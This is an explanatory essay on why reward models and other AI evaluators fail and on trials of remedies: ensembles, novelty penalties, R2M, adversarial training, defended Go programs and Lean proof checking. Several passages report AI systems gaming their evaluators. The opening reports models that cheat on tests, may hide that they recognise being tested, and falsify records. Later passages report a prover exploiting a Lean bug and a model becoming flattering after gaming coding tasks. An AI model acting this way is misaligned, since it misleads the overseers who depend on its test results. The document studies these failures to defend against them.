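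According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluator Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it. OpenAI also had difficulty interpreting o3's results in a test that tempts a model to falsify records. Between the late stage of o3's capabilities training and its release, the share of bad actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of answers that discussed grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about the grader.

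## Trials of remedies for AI evaluators

Trying a remedy also tests the explanation behind it. If reward models fail because a search reaches answers unlike their training data, lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers should restore the true quality of the answers selected. This penalty should do little if the models fail on answers that look ordinary. Trials of several kinds of remedy only partly support the explanation that unfamiliar answers cause the failures.

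### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too high will usually get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold model in place of human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four of the models score an answer at 0 and the fifth scores it at 10. Its mean score of 2 beats that of an answer all five score at 1, but it loses to that answer when the minimum is used, because its minimum is 0.

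People often disagree about which answer is better, so the researchers also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed. When they picked the best of 12,500 answers, combthe models gave a higher final true score than using a single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The true score did not decline with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it declined with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

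Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement both reduced the decline, but they stopped it completely only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced true quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human comparisons. They trained a language model from scratch five times, each with a different random seed, then made five reward models from each version. All 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy, but two made from different versions ranked a different answer first out of 16 more than half the time.

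Combining reward models built on different language models helped. When a single reward model chose summaries, a larger reward model scored them above the original policy's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent when five reward models built on the same language model chose together, and to 90 per cent when the five were built on five different language models.

Five unwanted behaviours persisted even in the more varied groups. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of answers in the comparison data were lists. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

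The reward models all scored these habits highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries in the comparison data, and every reward model seems to have extended that preference to lengths far outside the data. Combining reward models therefore reduces errors that depend on the random seed, but not errors that come from the data or the training method.

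*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically. If training finds the best policy for a KL penalty of weight λ, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Overrating an answer by 1 point therefore multiplies its probability relative to other answers by an extra e^(1/λ). That factor is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1, so a weak penalty greatly magnifies small errors.

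Averaging n reward models reduces their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose five reward models all overrate lists by 1 point and also make independent errors of about 1 point. Averaging cuts the independent error to about 0.45 points, but the shared 1-point error remains however many models are added. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true quality of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the models' shared view, whether or not that view is right. Their guarantee can also be very loose. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and λ is 0.1, the worst-case bound multiplies the remaining error by almost 5 billion, which makes it useless for a group of five.

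Using five reward models need not take five times the computing resources of using one, because the models can share a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and found about the same true score as with three separate reward models. However, scoring layers that share a network may be more likely to make the same errors.

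### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism directly. Their method, called caution, uses only ordinary answers to train a small network that predicts the reward model's internal features from an answer. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Best-of-n selection subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score.

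The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter language model and sampled up to 512 candidate answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | At 512 | MATH-500: peak | At 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak | At 512 |
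|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline, as the explanation predicts. But choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score (last row) did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on both harder sets. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from favoring typical answers, which are often right on these problems, rather than from catching the reward model's errors.

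Format also affected the results. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A missing format is much easier to detect than a mistake in reasoning.

The most elaborate predictors had about half the prediction error of the simple ones, but the answers selected using them were correct slightly less often. They had probably become good at predicting unfamiliar answers too, which weakens a penalty that relies on large prediction errors for those answers. Predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model's also worked poorly, with at most 74.9 per cent of selected answers correct at 512 candidates.

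Caution needs prompts but no human labels, and measuring unfamiliarity takes about as much compute as calculating the reward. It can miss an error on an answer that looks ordinary. For that reason, novelty scores were barely better than chance at spotting the bad plans in the Wall task. The round-trip check did better because it tested the prediction itself. A penalty can also reject an excellent answer just because it is unusual, which matters more in research or creative writing than in grade-school maths.

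### Updating the reward model during training

As reinforcement learning changes a policy, its answers become less like those a fixed reward model was trained on. Huang and colleagues' R2M method updates the reward model after every training step. It also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. For each prompt, R2M trains the reward model to score the highest- and lowest-scoring answers further apart. It updates only the final scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states, so it adds little computation to training.

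An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 28.4 per cent with a fixed reward model and 34.5 per cent with R2M. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate fell to 25.4 per cent. With R2M, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

These gains are surprising because R2M uses no new human judgements and ranks answers by the reward model's own scores. If the reward model wrongly favours apologies, as one did, the top answer will probably contain an apology and the update will strengthen the error. Huang and colleagues argue that the hidden states carry information about human preferences that the reward model lacks. R2M still differs from Kieto's retraining on real games and from an engineer's refitting of a surrogate after a new simulation, because both of those use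 new data from the target.

The trial is also a weak test of the explanation. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, so some of the improvement could come from features that both evaluators overrate. A stronger test would track human ratings of the answers during training, with and without the updates.

### Training on discovered failures

Developers can also search for answers that fool a reward model, label them as bad and train on them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to produce answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The researchers paired each such answer with an ordinary one, marked the ordinary one as better, and trained a new reward model on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs.

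The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed 100 per cent of the attacks on a model with 27 billion parameters, which overrated answers that just repeated the prompt. They confirmed 83 per cent on a model with 70 billion, which overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and 79 per cent on one with 340 billion, which overrated answers without punctuation.

AI judges did not always detect the attacks. A larger Llama model confirmed only 24 per cent of those on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, which was itself built on Llama. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 per cent under the same rules. One likely reason for the difference is that models from the same family share errors.

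After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one, although their peak quality was only slightly higher. The process took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. Adv-RM finds attacks through disagreement between two reward models, so it misses errors they share, just as a group of reward models does.

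When one attack stops working, another may still succeed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models against several kinds of attack and tested each model against all of them. Three of the attacks edit a bad answer in up to 512 steps to make it outscore a good one. One makes simple typing errors and word changes, another swaps words using the model's gradients, and the third makes natural-sounding swaps using a language model. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table shows the success rates.

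| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training worked best against the attack it used and helped only a little against natural swaps, which none of these methods covered. Even there, the attack on the combined model needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. The combined training also improved the policies that later learned from the reward model. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred their answers 46 per cent of the time, preferred those of ordinarily trained policies 40 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

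### Defending Go programs

Go programs should be easier to defend than reward models, because they already play far better than people. Tseng and colleagues tested defences against the ring strategy that Wang and colleagues had discovered. KataGo's developers had already begun adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. Tseng's team also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They then trained new attackers against these versions and against their own program, which used a different type of network.

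| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
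| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs rarely lost to attacks they had trained on. Nearly all the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside. People find these differences minor and can easily learn to defend against all the variations. The programs seem to have learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general rule.

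The separate attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the nine-round program. Within the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might produce a secure program, if researchers can find attacks with less computing. These results date from 2024.

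### Exact proof checkers

For some tasks, developers can replace the approximate evaluator with an exact one. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules. An ordinary grader might give high marks to a proof that merely reads well, but Lean rejects it if a step is missing, however many attempts an AI system makes.

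In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has been certified in Lean and that human experts have read and understood it. A long search against a reward model often ends in a worthless answer with a high score. Here a long search produced a real proof, which suggests that the harm comes from errors in the evaluator rather than from heavy searching itself.

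The formal statement still only approximately matches what people meant by it. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will accept a proof that a − b + b does not always equal a, since 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. The proof is correct, but someone who forgot this convention would misread the result.

This gap has affected real results. In late 2025, an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem from a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean accepted the proof. Aristotle had solved the problem as worded on the list, which turned out to be easier than the version in an earlier paper.

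Models can also exploit faults in the checking software. In 2025, a theorem-proving model from DeepSeek learned to use a Lean command that left a step unproved, because a bug in that version of Lean hid the warning. The bug affected how Lean reported problems, but not the core program that checks proofs. Developers can guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second, independently written checker, much as speedrunners check an emulator by replaying a run on a real console.

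Most of what people ask of AI systems has no formal specification. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a story good or medical advice helpful. A software developer can sometimes state precisely what a program must do and require a proof that it does, but that takes far more work than writing a few tests.

### Costs and remaining errors

| Remedy | Main extra cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
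| Several reward models | Training and running each one, or less with a shared network | Errors that all of them share |
| Caution | A small network and some extra computing per answer | Errors on ordinary-looking answers |
| R2M | Very little | Errors that its own scores reinforce |
| Training on failures | About three times the computing in Adv-RM | Failures that the attacker did not find |
| Exact checker | Writing a precise statement, where one is possible | Wrong statements and software bugs |

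The cheap remedies rely on information from the reward model or others like it. They can show that a score is unreliable, but they cannot correct errors that the models share because of their data. Correcting those errors takes new information about the target, such as human judgements of the optimised answers, and collecting it is usually the most expensive part.

The remedies can also work together. Coste and colleagues found that combining reward models still helped when they used larger models or more data, and that it worked best with a small KL penalty.

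### Whether repairs only move the failure

There is good evidence for the objection that each repair just moves the failure elsewhere. New ring attacks beat the defended Go programs. The Qwen process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested withstood a search for misleading tokens, but gave full marks to an empty introduction once a policy was trained against it. Suppressing a reward model's bias towards length can lead a policy to use flattery instead.

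After repairs, though, new failures are often harder to find than the old ones were. The original ring attack beat an undefended KataGo in 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. A separate attacker beat the nine-round version in only 4 per cent of games at the same setting, although the attacker from the last round remained dangerous at much deeper searches.

Some repairs also protect against attacks that were not used in training. In the reward models that Tamber and colleagues tested, training against inserted sentences cut the success rate of simple edits from 93 to 85 per cent. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an "auditor" trained to recognise exploits from a reward model's internal features while another model searched for them. An auditor trained in one domain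 helped to suppress exploits in others. Exploitation also spread between domains, as when a model that had learned to game coding tasks became more flattering without being rewarded for flattery.

The usefulness of a repair therefore depends on what is searching for the remaining errors. A policy under a KL penalty explores a limited range of answers, so making errors rarer or harder to reach can be enough to keep training useful. But an adversary that can retrain after every repair needs only one remaining error, and adversaries of this kind kept finding errors in Go programs.

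With an exact checker, failures can occur only in the statement or the software. That leaves much less to defend, because a statement may take a few lines while its proof takes thousands, and people can read the statement before the search begins. The protection is weaker if the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, since it can then search for a statement that sounds right and is easy to prove.
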